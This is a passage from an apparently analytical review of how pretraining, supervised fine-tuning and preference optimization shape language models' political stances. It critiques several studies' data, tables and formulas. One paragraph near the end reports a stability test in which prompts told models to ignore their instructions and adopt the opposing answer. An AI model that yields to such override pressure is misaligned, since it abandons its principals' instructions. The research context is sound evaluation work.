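The base model already leaned the same way as the later checkpoints on these issues. It favoured a larger welfare state and more environmental protection, for example, and opposed restrictive migration policy. Later training changed the strength of the stances but not their direction. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the match between data and model already exists after pretraining.

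That conclusion holds better for the direction of the stances than for their size, because a correlation measures only whether the model's stances are strongest on the issues where the data's stances are strongest. If SFT had doubled every stance, the correlation would be the same. Stances were significantly stronger in the SFT data than in the pretraining data on five of the eight issues, and post-trained models expressed most of their stances more strongly than the base model did. The correlations are also imprecise because they cover only eight issues. The 95 per cent interval is 0.62 to 0.99 for the base model against the pretraining data and 0.80 to 0.99 for the SFT model, so the rise from the base model to the SFT model could easily be due to chance.

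The base model's stances are also hard to trace to a particular dataset. The stances in all three families' pretraining datasets are closely correlated (0.96 on average), and the SFT and DPO data lean the same way on every issue, so a model that leans left on welfare would match any of them. Olmo 3's midtraining data also included instructions with answers, so its base model was not trained only on web text.

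Pythia is a small counterexample, because it leaned slightly towards restrictive migration policy although its training documents leaned against such policy. But many of its answers were invalid, and its overall correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant. Ceron and colleagues stress that their results are associations, and that changing the data might not change a model's stances in proportion.

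### Love and freedom

A stronger test keeps the later training the same and varies the base model. If differences between the models remain, the later training cannot have caused them. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran this test on reward models, which score answers in PPO. Developers normally make a reward model by training a copy of a language model on preference pairs.

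The researchers had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier comparison covered two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

Christian and colleagues extended this to ten leading reward models, 54 versions of the question and two word lists from psychology. One list covers agency (individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills") and the other communion (relationships, with words such as "friends" and "family"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both groups still averaged more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. The Gemma-based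 models averaged five communion words and no agency words, and the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

They found the same split in the underlying language models when they compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns, first in the instruction-tuned versions and then in the pretrained ones. The pretrained Llama ranked agency words higher than the pretrained Gemma did, before any SFT or preference optimization.

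To find out how much the split meant among all the other differences between the two models, they gave every word a score:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that Gemma gives the word and $q$ the probability that Llama gives it. The first factor keeps words that neither model would produce from dominating the comparison, and the second is positive if Llama favours the word. Out of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, just ahead of a formatting symbol. This comparison used the instruction-tuned versions of the models, so some of the distance between the two words may come from post-training.

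Finally, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical settings and data. In a run on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed for about a third of the training, and then stopped narrowing before it closed. In further runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs, substantially reducing the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both even after that many. Another team's pair of reward models still showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team had used a method designed to preserve the underlying language model's abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

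This is better evidence of inheritance than a correlation, because the researchers controlled the later training. But it is only indirect evidence about SFT. A one-word answer to a vague question reveals little about a value, and a reward model scores answers instead of writing them. The reward models also started from instruction-tuned models, so they inherited the combined effects of pretraining and earlier post-training. The comparison of pretrained models shows that the split began before SFT, but not how much SFT added. The preference data also may not have had much to do with love and freedom, and training on pairs that barely involve a value puts little pressure on a model to change it.

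### Why base models are hard to score

Measuring the size of SFT's effect requires a score for the base model, and that score is the weakest part of the measurement because a base model only continues text. When Bhatia and colleagues asked the base version of Llama 3 8B about teaching gender identities in schools, it argued in favour at length and then asked readers to let "us" know what they thought in the comments below. It was writing a plausible blog post, and another sample might have taken a different stance. An average over such answers describes the range of authors the model can imitate, while the same average after SFT describes something closer to a single speaker.

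Ceron and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. Base models follow instructions poorly even when the researchers write the prompt as text to continue, and this weakens the measured stance. The base version of Olmo 3 had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues. A model can score close to zero either because it fails to interpret the question correctly or because it leans neither way on the issue.

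Failures to answer also distort Bhatia and colleagues' figures, in a direction that depends on the dataset. Suppose a base model answers the question 80 per cent of the time, and its answers are split 0.50 support, 0.25 neutral and 0.25 opposition. In the other 20 per cent it writes something irrelevant, which the judge marks as neutral. Its measured profile will be 0.40 support, 0.40 neutral and 0.20 opposition. If SFT teaches it to answer every time and changes nothing else, support will appear to rise by 0.10 and the neutral share to fall by 0.15. The measured effect would therefore be too large for Alpaca, which mostly raises support, and too small for WildChat, which raises the neutral share.

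This problem may be limited. If Alpaca had mainly taught the models to answer, their neutral shares should have fallen. In Llama 3 3B, the neutral share on immigration did not change, and support grew by as much as opposition shrank. So either some answers changed from opposition to support, or the base model was imitating opponents of immigration whom the trained model no longer imitates.

Comparing the WildChat and Alpaca versions of each model directly avoids the problem. Both versions started from the same base, so subtracting one drift from the other cancels the base score and leaves the difference between the two finished models. On immigration, the neutral share differs by 0.37, 0.35, 0.31 and 0.38 in the four models, and support is lower in the WildChat versions by 0.27, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.27. These effects are large, and they are remarkably similar given that two companies pretrained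 the base models on different data.

The choice of SFT data therefore has a strong and repeatable effect on a model's stances, at least for these two datasets. But this comparison doesn't measure how far SFT moved either model from its pretrained stances.

### Creating a position or selecting one

There are two ways to read all this. On one reading, SFT creates positions: the model had no real view on immigration, and the example answers gave it one. On the other, pretraining supplies many positions and SFT selects among them. A simple formula makes the difference clearer. Treat the model as a mixture of the kinds of writer it can imitate:

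$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\,\pi_k(y \mid x)$$

Each $\pi_k$ describes how one kind of writer would answer the prompt $x$, and $w_k(x)$ is how much weight the model gives to that writer. If SFT selects, it mostly changes the $w_k(x)$, whereas if it creates, it changes the $\pi_k$ or adds new ones. A neural network doesn't contain a list of writers, so this is only a way of stating the two readings.

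Several results suggest that SFT selects among values a model can already express. Before SFT, Llama 3 3B already produced text both supporting and opposing abortion. The changes during SFT came early, often by the first checkpoint, which is easier to explain if training made responses the model could already give more likely. The base version of Olmo 3 already leaned in the direction its later versions took. The neutral persona that appeared after SFT on WildChat may also have come from pretraining. Web pages collected after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 include many examples of a chatbot denying that it has opinions, and recent base models were probably trained on some of them.

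None of these results is decisive. The model had already trained on 64,000 examples by the first WildChat checkpoint, so it had ample opportunity to learn something new. The weakest form of the selection reading, that pretraining made the finished model's position available, is also hard to refute, because a model trained on trillions of tokens gives some probability to almost any opinion. For the same reason, it explains very little about which position the finished model takes.

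This reading can be tested if it predicts that SFT needs fewer examples to bring out a common position than a rare one. Suppose one kind of writer has a weight of 0.30 in the base model and another has 0.001. On a log-odds scale, which is close to the scale on which a network's outputs add up, the first is 0.85 below an even chance and the second is 6.9 below, so training would have to move the second about eight times as far to reach an even chance. An experiment could count how many examples each takes, but Bhatia and colleagues did not vary how common a position was before SFT, and Ceron and colleagues did no training of their own.

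Some researchers have begun to design pretraining around the idea of selection. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) regard the usual assistant as a random mix of personas inherited from pretraining text. Their method aims to instill one well-defined persona during pretraining. They write a constitution, a document setting out the persona's values, and have another language model use it to write short first-person reflections on pretraining documents. They insert each reflection into its document after a special marker and train the model to predict both. For example, a news report on a border closure might contain a passage in which the future assistant considers what is at stake for the people involved.

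Post-training then attaches the assistant to this persona instead of assembling a new one, a process the researchers call persona binding. The design could be used to distinguish the two readings. A researcher could pretrain two models on the same documents, with reflections that take opposite views of immigration, and then give both the same SFT data with no answers on the subject. If the finished assistants disagreed about immigration, SFT would have selected positions the models learned in pretraining, since its data could not have created them.

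## Why does preference optimization on common datasets change stances so little?

For their second experiment, Bhatia and colleagues trained the finished SFT models further on one of two popular preference datasets. UltraFeedback consists of answers that various language models gave to a wide range of prompts. GPT-4 rated the answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and the chosen response in each pair is the one with the higher average rating. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, contains conversations in which people picked the more helpful or the less harmful of two replies. The researchers used 60,908 pairs from each dataset and trained for three epochs, separately with PPO, DPO and SimPO.

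They report "minimal to no value drift" and conclude that preference optimization on such data maintains the stances SFT established, but their figures support only a weaker claim.

### The size of the changes

The published figures for UltraFeedback cover three topics. The table compares them with the changes that SFT on WildChat had caused in Llama 3 3B, the model Bhatia and colleagues use to illustrate this experiment. Each row gives the change in one stance.

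| Topic and stance | SFT on WildChat | PPO after SFT | DPO after SFT | SimPO after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | −0.30 | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion, neutral | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Abortion, oppose | −0.43 | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Immigration, support | −0.12 | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration, neutral | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Immigration, oppose | −0.26 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
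| Climate change, support | −0.03 | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate change, neutral | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Climate change, oppose | −0.21 | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

Preference optimization changed stances fairly little on abortion. SFT had raised the neutral share by 0.73, and none of the three algorithms lowered it by more than 0.13. The changes on climate change were larger. SimPO raised support by 0.27, which is more than SFT had changed any stance on the topic, and lowered the neutral share by 0.24, almost exactly what SFT had added. PPO reversed nearly three quarters of SFT's increase in the neutral share. The results for immigration were in between. Averaged over the three topics, SFT raised the neutral share by 0.45, and preference optimization then lowered it by 0.11 (PPO), 0.12 (DPO) or 0.17 (SimPO).

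Some of the smaller numbers may be noise, because each average rests on only 50 questions. If the probability of a stance varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a topic's average would be about ±0.08. Comparisons between checkpoints are somewhat more precise, because every checkpoint gets the same questions. A change of 0.05 could still easily be due to chance, but one of 0.27 could not. The neutral share also fell under all three algorithms on all three topics, although these nine results come from only three training runs and so aren't independent.

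Bhatia and colleagues write that DPO changes stances slightly more than PPO and SimPO do. That is true of abortion, the topic they chart, but SimPO changed stances more than DPO on immigration, and both SimPO and PPO did on climate change. The results can't be used to rank the algorithms, because the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. For SFT it was twice as high as for DPO. The researchers took these settings from earlier work on each method, so the comparison reflects how developers tend to use the algorithms rather than the effect of the algorithms alone.

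Drift time measures how early a stance changes, not how much it changes. The paper also cites low drift times as a sign of stability, and most of those for preference optimization are between 0.14 and 0.42. But SFT on WildChat, which changed stances a great deal, mostly had drift times of 0.09.

The evidence from HH-RLHF is more limited because the researchers plot results for only one topic, abortion, and one model. The model's stances hardly change under any of the three algorithms. But abortion was also the topic on which UltraFeedback had the least effect under PPO and SimPO, so this result doesn't rule out a larger shift on climate change.

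The stance profile left by SFT on WildChat therefore mostly survived on two of the three topics, but its neutrality on the third mostly disappeared under two of the three algorithms. On immigration and climate change, PPO and SimPO turned neutral answers into support, while DPO turned them mainly into opposition. This suggests that UltraFeedback didn't clearly favor one stance on immigration, because all three algorithms used the same pairs and should otherwise have moved the model in the same direction.

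### The value gap

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to a low "value gap" in standard datasets. They say the chosen and rejected responses usually take the same position and differ only in style or tone, so comparing them gives the model little information about which position to take.

To measure this, they had GPT-4o judge the stance of both answers in pairs that resembled V-PRISM questions. The gap is the Euclidean distance between the two sets of stance probabilities:

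$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{s}\big(q_s(x, y_w) - q_s(x, y_l)\big)^2}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $q_s$, as before, is the probability that an answer takes stance $s$. The distance is 0 when GPT-4o gives both answers the same stance probabilities. It reaches its maximum of about 1.41 when GPT-4o is certain that one answer supports the topic and the other opposes it. In both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the distances are mostly small, with a large peak near 0.

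In an invented preference pair for "Should we stop immigration?", the chosen response has headings and sets out four arguments on each side, while the rejected response is a single paragraph that mentions jobs and housing and then trails off. GPT-4o might score the chosen response 0.05 for support, 0.90 for neutral and 0.05 for oppose, and the rejected response 0.08, 0.86 and 0.06. The distance between the two sets of scores is 0.05. If the chosen response had defended immigration and the rejected one had attacked it, the distance would have been above 1.

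A simplified model shows what training can learn from such a pair. Suppose the log-probability of an answer depended only on how neutral it is, $S(y)$, and how well structured it is, $F(y)$:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = a\,S(y) + b\,F(y) + c$$

Training adjusts $a$ and $b$. Preference optimization tries to widen the difference between the two answers, which is

$$\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = a\,\big(S(y_w) - S(y_l)\big) + b\,\big(F(y_w) - F(y_l)\big)$$

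Both answers are about equally neutral, so the first bracket is close to zero. Changing $a$ therefore has almost no effect, and the model learns to prefer structure. SFT on the chosen response alone would have no second answer to subtract, so it would raise both $a$ and $b$. The model would then learn neutrality from an example picked for its headings.

The same cancellation applies to the reward model in PPO, because it learns from the same comparisons. But Christian and colleagues found that a reward model also keeps leanings from the language model it was built from. PPO could therefore push a model towards a stance that it did not learn from any pair in the dataset. This might explain why support for climate action rose by 0.20, though Bhatia and colleagues did not test whether their reward model had that leaning.

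A real network also doesn't store neutrality and structure separately. If well-structured answers in pretraining text tended to favour climate action, teaching the model to structure its answers would also raise its support for climate action. A low value gap makes a large, consistent change of position less likely, but doesn't guarantee that positions will stay the same.

The distance has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a dataset consistently favours one side. Imagine 1,000 pairs, of which 900 have no gap and 100 have a large one. If the preferred response favours immigration in 50 of those 100 pairs and opposes it in the other 50, their effects roughly cancel. If it favours immigration in 95, the dataset has a fairly consistent political message, but the distances would be the same. The distance also depends on the judge's definition of neutral, which is broad. A pair consisting of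 a refusal to discuss abortion and a careful survey of the debate would have a distance near 0, although training on it would teach the model something important about how to handle the subject.

### Few pairs on the subject, and little variety among them

A preference dataset can also have little effect on stances because few of its pairs concern the topics being tested. For a later experiment, Bhatia and colleagues retrieved 9,453 prompts on their 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, equal to about 8 per cent of the number of pairs they had trained on. Most pairs in either dataset are probably about something else. When the researchers wrote opposing answers to the retrieved prompts and trained only on those, DPO shifted stances considerably. But this dataset had both a larger gap between paired answers and a far higher share of relevant pairs than the standard ones, so the experiment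 can't fully separate the two explanations.

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), an early audit of HH-RLHF, gives some idea of what the pairs are about. The researchers derived seven groups of human values from articles in nine journals, most of them philosophical, and five researchers assigned 6,501 texts from the dataset to these groups. They labelled 200 of the texts independently and agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). Of the 6,501 texts, 37.0 per cent were labelled "information seeking" and 30.8 per cent "wisdom/knowledge". The smallest group, justice and human and animal rights, made up 3.1 per cent. The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets, where the two information-related groups again dominated.

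Bhatia and colleagues cite this audit as agreeing with their finding that pairs often differ only in style or tone, but it supports that finding only indirectly. Obi and colleagues labelled each text by itself and did not measure how the chosen response differed from the rejected one. Two replies could both be labelled "wisdom/knowledge" and still give opposite advice on immigration. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens of each text. The two conversations in an HH-RLHF pair are identical up to the last reply, so for longer conversations the classifier would often have received only the shared part. The audit does show that questions of rights and justice are a small part of the dataset.

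*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that candidate answers resemble each other. The study compared people with models on two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones, and the second from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression. On the first dimension, for example, a chatbot could answer "I'm struggling with a loss" by referring to the person's faith or by giving secular advice about healing.

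YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked a favourite from four answers, which included one for each end of a dimension of values. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their answers were on the secular-rational and self-expressive side. These positions matched only 41 per cent of the human preferences.

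This matters for preference data because annotators can choose only among the answers they see. Developers usually produce these by sampling one model several times, or by sampling several models. Zhang and colleagues found that when they sampled four answers from one model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 per cent of the time on average, and at least one expressed survival values 30 per cent of the time. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because more random wording doesn't necessarily mean more varied values. When they instead asked a model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent.

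They then tested how much this affects training. They took prompts from PRISM, the dataset V-PRISM also comes from, and made three sets of candidate answers. One came from repeated sampling of a single Llama model, one from the 21 models used for the original PRISM, and one from the request for diverse values. A GPT-4o judge chose the preferred response in each pair according to a fixed rule, such as "whichever is more traditional". The labels therefore followed a consistent preference in all three sets, and only the candidates differed.

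The trained models beat the original ones on the target value only slightly more often than chance with the sampled candidates, but roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the time with the diverse ones. The same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, and on hand-labelled comparisons it was right only 85.8 per cent of the time for one dimension and 78.3 per cent for the other. The trained models may therefore have learned some of its quirks. But the researchers used that judge in all three cases, so its errors can't easily explain the difference.

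This is a more controlled test of the value-gap explanation than a histogram of distances, because Zhang and colleagues changed the candidates but kept the prompts and the labelling rule the same. Their results also complicate the contrast between SFT and preference optimization, since DPO, GRPO, and SFT on the chosen responses all failed when the candidates were too similar. They applied SFT to models that were already assistants, using examples that closely resembled what those models would have written anyway. Bhatia and colleagues instead applied SFT to base models, using answers from a different company's chatbot. Part of SFT's apparent effect on stances may therefore come from how much its examples differ from what the model would already write.

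The two studies measure different things, since a dataset could lack traditional answers and still contain arguments for and against a carbon tax. Zhang and colleagues also did not test UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, so their result makes a low value gap in those datasets plausible but does not confirm it.

### Caution and compliance

Paired responses that differ little in stance on 11 political topics can still differ in other values. For example, the makers of HH-RLHF asked people to compare answers for harmlessness. If one reply explains how to pick a lock on someone else's house and the other declines, the two differ greatly in caution but not in stance on immigration or abortion.

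*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to find such differences without deciding in advance what to look for. For each pair of answers, the researchers subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents complicated data with a few simple features at a time, to learn 32 recurring differences, or features, for each dataset. A language model read pairs that showed each feature strongly and wrote a short description of it. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held equal.

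This method separates what the researchers call measurable preferences (how the two answers differ) from expressed preferences (which differences predict people's choices). They applied it to seven datasets, including HH-RLHF and PRISM but not UltraFeedback. The table lists some of the features related to caution. LMArena is a public website where users compare answers from two models.

| Dataset | What one answer does and the other doesn't | How often the feature occurs | Effect on win rate |
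|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | 9% | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | 23% | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | 20% | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | 23% | −8 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | 16% | −31 points |

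These pairs differ in a value, and people's choices depend on it, but the preferences are not overwhelming. A 14-point effect means that an answer refusing an illegal request has roughly a 57 per cent chance of winning, against 43 per cent for one that engages with it. Preferences also conflict between datasets. People labelling HH-RLHF tended to favour refusal when a request was dangerous, while LMArena's users penalised refusals more than anything else the method found there. A developer who mixes the two datasets, as is common, may be training a model in opposite directions on refusals.

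With 32 features per dataset, the method can miss rare differences. For example, a disagreement about the death penalty that occurs in one pair out of 500 would probably not get a feature. When used to predict people's choices, the features achieved on average 67 per cent of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so the percentages describe only the more subjective part of each dataset.

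The PRISM results are the most directly relevant to stances. Zhang and colleagues found that PRISM's answers were too similar to teach a model traditional values, but Movva and colleagues found that in about a fifth of cases the answers differed in whether they gave an opinion. Both findings can be true if sampled answers differ more in whether they express an opinion than in which opinion they express. Training on such data would then mainly change how often a model stays neutral.

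That resembles the UltraFeedback results, where the neutral share fell in every run but what replaced it varied by algorithm. SFT on WildChat had taught the models to open with a disclaimer, and raters who look for helpfulness and instruction-following would tend to rate such answers lower. A model that stops using disclaimers has to say something else, and some of that will favour one side. Sun and colleagues' finding that DPO changed Olmo's values largely by making refusals rarer suggests the same mechanism. For UltraFeedback this is a conjecture, because Bhatia and colleagues did not count refusals separately.

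## What happens when the same opinions are taught by different methods in different orders?

SFT on WildChat and DPO on UltraFeedback differ in both data and method, so comparing the results can't show how much the method matters. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching models the same opinions on the same questions with SFT, DPO and GRPO. They varied only the method, the order of the stages and the share of each side's opinions.

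### The experiment

The researchers used the OpinionQA survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, college graduates from people with at most a high-school education, or evangelical Protestants from everyone else. They trained the models on half of each set, with 25 rewordings of every question. They left the other half, the "uncovered" questions, out of training.

The party corpus contained 2,500 examples and came in eleven versions, with Democratic answers making up 0 per cent, 10 per cent and so on up to 100 per cent. Each method uses the mixture differently. With 70 per cent Democratic answers:

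- SFT trains the model to give the Democratic majority's answer in 70 per cent of the examples and the Republican majority's answer in the rest.
- DPO always pairs the two answers, and the Democratic one is the chosen response in 70 per cent of the pairs.
- GRPO draws a target answer each time a prompt comes up, with a 70 per cent chance of the Democratic one. It then rewards whichever of the model's eight sampled answers match the target.

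The researchers trained three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B) with SFT alone, with SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, and with SFT followed by both in either order. To isolate the effect of the last stage, they used a balanced corpus for every earlier stage, so most models entered the last stage with an agreement score close to 0.5 (equal agreement with both groups).

### Models lean further than their data

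On covered questions, the trained models usually favoured the majority side more strongly than their data did. The table gives the amplification scores, averaged over the three models and the three pairs of groups. A negative score means the models favoured the majority side less strongly than their data did.

| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +0.15 | −0.05 |
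| SFT, then DPO | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +0.04 | −0.10 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +0.13 | −0.09 |

These effects are large, because the highest possible average is 0.25. A model trained on 90 per cent Democratic answers, for example, can exceed its data by only 0.10. After SFT on 60 per cent Democratic answers, Llama had an agreement score of 0.72. When DPO and then GRPO followed a balanced SFT stage, Llama reached a similar score, 0.74, only with 80 per cent Democratic answers in the GRPO stage.

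The paths ending in GRPO amplified least, but this varied between models. With SFT followed by GRPO on the education questions, amplification was 0.15 for Llama and 0.01 for Qwen. Long enough training on the GRPO objective should produce strong amplification, because if 70 per cent of the targets are Democratic, a model earns the most reward by always giving the Democratic answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that amplification was low because GRPO had too little to learn from. When most of a model's sampled answers pick the same option, their rewards barely differ. DPO makes models very confident, which would explain why GRPO had the least effect after it.

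Much of the amplification may come from how the researchers scored answers. They recorded only the option to which a model gave the highest probability. Suppose a model learned the 70/30 mixture perfectly and gave the Democratic answer a probability of 0.7 on every question. The researchers would always record the Democratic answer, so the model would have an agreement score of 1.0 and the highest possible amplification score. A chatbot that sampled its answers from the same probabilities would still give the Republican answer to about three users in ten.

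To test whether the amplification came from scoring only a model's most likely answer, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for all the options with the actual distribution of answers in each group. Amplification was lower on all five paths, with the largest drop for SFT, but it did not disappear. They conclude that the scoring method does not cause the effect.

The check does not fully support that conclusion, because the two groups' answers are often similar. Suppose 55 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans agree with a statement, and a model trained on 60 per cent Democratic answers agrees with a probability of 0.60. The model matches its data exactly, but it is 5 points from the Democrats and 15 from the Republicans. The new score divides that 10-point difference by the 10-point gap between the groups, which gives 1.0, or complete agreement with Democrats.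 This score can therefore also show amplification where there is none. A better test would compare the model's probability of the Democratic answer directly with that answer's share of the corpus.

The confidence figures come closer to such a test. Liu and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when the model is certain of one. After SFT on a balanced corpus, confidence was below 0.25, as expected if the model had roughly learned an even split. It was about 0.7 when DPO followed SFT, and over 0.9 when GRPO followed DPO. On a question with two options, 0.7 means the model gives one of them a probability of about 95 per cent. These models had agreement scores near 0.5 because they were confidently Democratic on some questions and confidently Republican on others. DPO therefore made models more one-sided than their data on individual questions,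 while much of SFT's amplification may result from the scoring.

Amplification mostly disappeared when models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and it became negative on the two paths ending in DPO. This may be because the first words of a chain of reasoning rarely commit the model to a side, so choosing the most likely word at each step is no longer the same as choosing the majority's answer.

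### Opinions or option numbers

The researchers also tested the trained models with the options in reverse order, so that the number 1 stood for what had been the last option. In most cases, this reversed the lean, so that more Democratic training data made a model's answers more Republican. The models had apparently learned to answer particular questions with particular numbers, and kept giving those numbers when their meanings changed. Replacing the numbers with letters weakened the link between the training mixture and the answers, slightly after SFT alone but much more on other paths.

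A learned preference for certain answer numbers could even explain part of the shift on uncovered questions. In the religion set, the evangelical majority's answer had the higher number on 67 per cent of the covered questions. A model that had learned only to prefer high numbers would probably seem more evangelical on new questions too.

Option order also affects ordinary chat models. Reversing the order changed the answers of the three models' instruction-tuned versions more than any other change tested to the wording or labels. The experiment still allows a fair comparison of how SFT, DPO and GRPO overwrite a learned response, because all three used the same numbered options. But it is weaker evidence of the opinions a model expresses when it discusses immigration in its own words.

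Amplification also persisted in several other checks, including runs with different random seeds and runs with five times as many general-knowledge examples as opinion examples. For most runs, the researchers used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Training all the weights of a smaller Qwen model made amplification somewhat stronger.

### Removing a lean

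To test how easily later training removes a lean, Liu and colleagues used SFT to give eleven copies of Llama different party preferences, with scores from 0.00 (always Republican) to 0.99. They then trained each copy further on each of the eleven mixtures.

Whatever the model's starting point, a second round of SFT made it balanced at some training mixture between 40 and 60 per cent Democratic answers, while DPO on a balanced corpus barely moved it. The model that always gave Republican answers was still Republican after DPO with 60 per cent Democratic pairs, roughly neutral with 70 per cent, and Democratic with 80 per cent.

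The difference follows from what each loss rewards. If a share $q$ of the SFT examples gives the Democratic answer, the SFT loss is lowest when the model gives that answer with probability $q$, wherever it started. DPO measures every change against the reference model, so its loss is lowest when the odds of the Democratic answer ($D$) over the Republican one ($R$) are

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(D)}{\pi_\theta(R)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(D)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(R)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

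Here $q$ is the share of pairs in which the Democratic answer is chosen, and $\beta$, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly DPO holds the model to the reference. On a balanced corpus, $q/(1-q)$ is 1, so the loss is lowest when the model does not change. With 60 per cent Democratic pairs, the odds of the Democratic answer rise by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that is 1,000 times as likely to give the Republican answer as the Democratic one would need about 67 per cent Democratic pairs to become balanced. That fits the results for the most Republican model, although this may be partly luck, since real training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum.

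The balanced corpus also shows that pairs with opposing answers cancel out unless the chosen responses consistently favour one side. This may be another reason common preference datasets change stances so little.

Paths with GRPO were the least predictable. Starting from the most Republican model, GRPO did not produce even a neutral one at any mixture, including 100 per cent Democratic. Presumably all eight sampled answers were Republican, so each received a reward of zero and the model had nothing to learn from. The table shows how many of the eleven starting models did not become balanced at any final mixture.

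| Training after the first SFT | Llama | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second SFT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO or GRPO alone | at most 2 each | at most 2 each | at most 2 each |
| DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| GRPO, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

The last two rows are not directly comparable with the others. On the three-stage paths, the researchers used the starting mixture for both the initial SFT and the second stage, so these models had learned the lean twice before the researchers tried to remove it. The learning rate was also 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO and GRPO. Running DPO on balanced data at a higher rate would not remove a lean, because its loss on that data is already at its minimum. But SFT's higher rate might have helped the second SFT replace old answers so thoroughly.

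### Models with the same score can differ in stability

A model's agreement score does not show how easily its answers can be changed. Liu and colleagues tested 297 versions of Llama with five kinds of pressure. Two added text to the prompt, one reporting that other people or researchers favour the opposing answer and the other telling the model to ignore its instructions and give that answer. A third altered the network's activations while it answered. The last two changed the weights, one by halving the changes from the final training stage and the other by fine-tuning on 40 examples of the opposing side's answers.

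The flip rate is the share of answers matching a model's favoured group that the model changed to the other group's answer under pressure. The table shows the average flip rates for models that leaned Democratic after two training stages, grouped by which way they leaned after the first stage.

| Lean after first SFT | Told to give the opposing answer | Final stage halved | Fine-tuned on 40 opposing examples |
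|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

The prompt most often changed the answers of models that were neutral after the first stage. It rarely changed the answers of models trained to give Republican answers first and Democratic ones later, but these models were the least stable when the researchers altered their weights. Halving the weight changes from the final stage switched more than half of their Democratic answers back to Republican ones.

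Most of that instability came from the models that DPO had converted. Halving the final stage flipped 94 per cent of their Democratic answers, compared with 38 per cent for models converted by a second SFT. Fine-tuning on 40 Republican examples flipped 63 per cent for the DPO group and 21 per cent for the SFT group. Only three of these models had been converted by DPO and five by SFT, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the gap fits the idea that DPO shifts the odds set by the first SFT, while a second SFT largely replaces them. If a developer used DPO to correct a political lean, a small amount of later fine-tuning could bring it back.

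In Qwen and OLMo, the first stage had the same effect on resistance to prompts, and models that later training had changed were again less stable. The effect of altering the activations did not vary consistently with training history across the three models.

### Passing a lean to another model

Developers often train a small "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher", a process called distillation. Liu and colleagues used pairs of Llama teachers with opposite leanings. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three tests that contain no opinion questions: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and WinoGrande (choosing which of two options fills a gap in a sentence). The researchers trained separate students on each teacher's answers, then gave the students the opinion survey.

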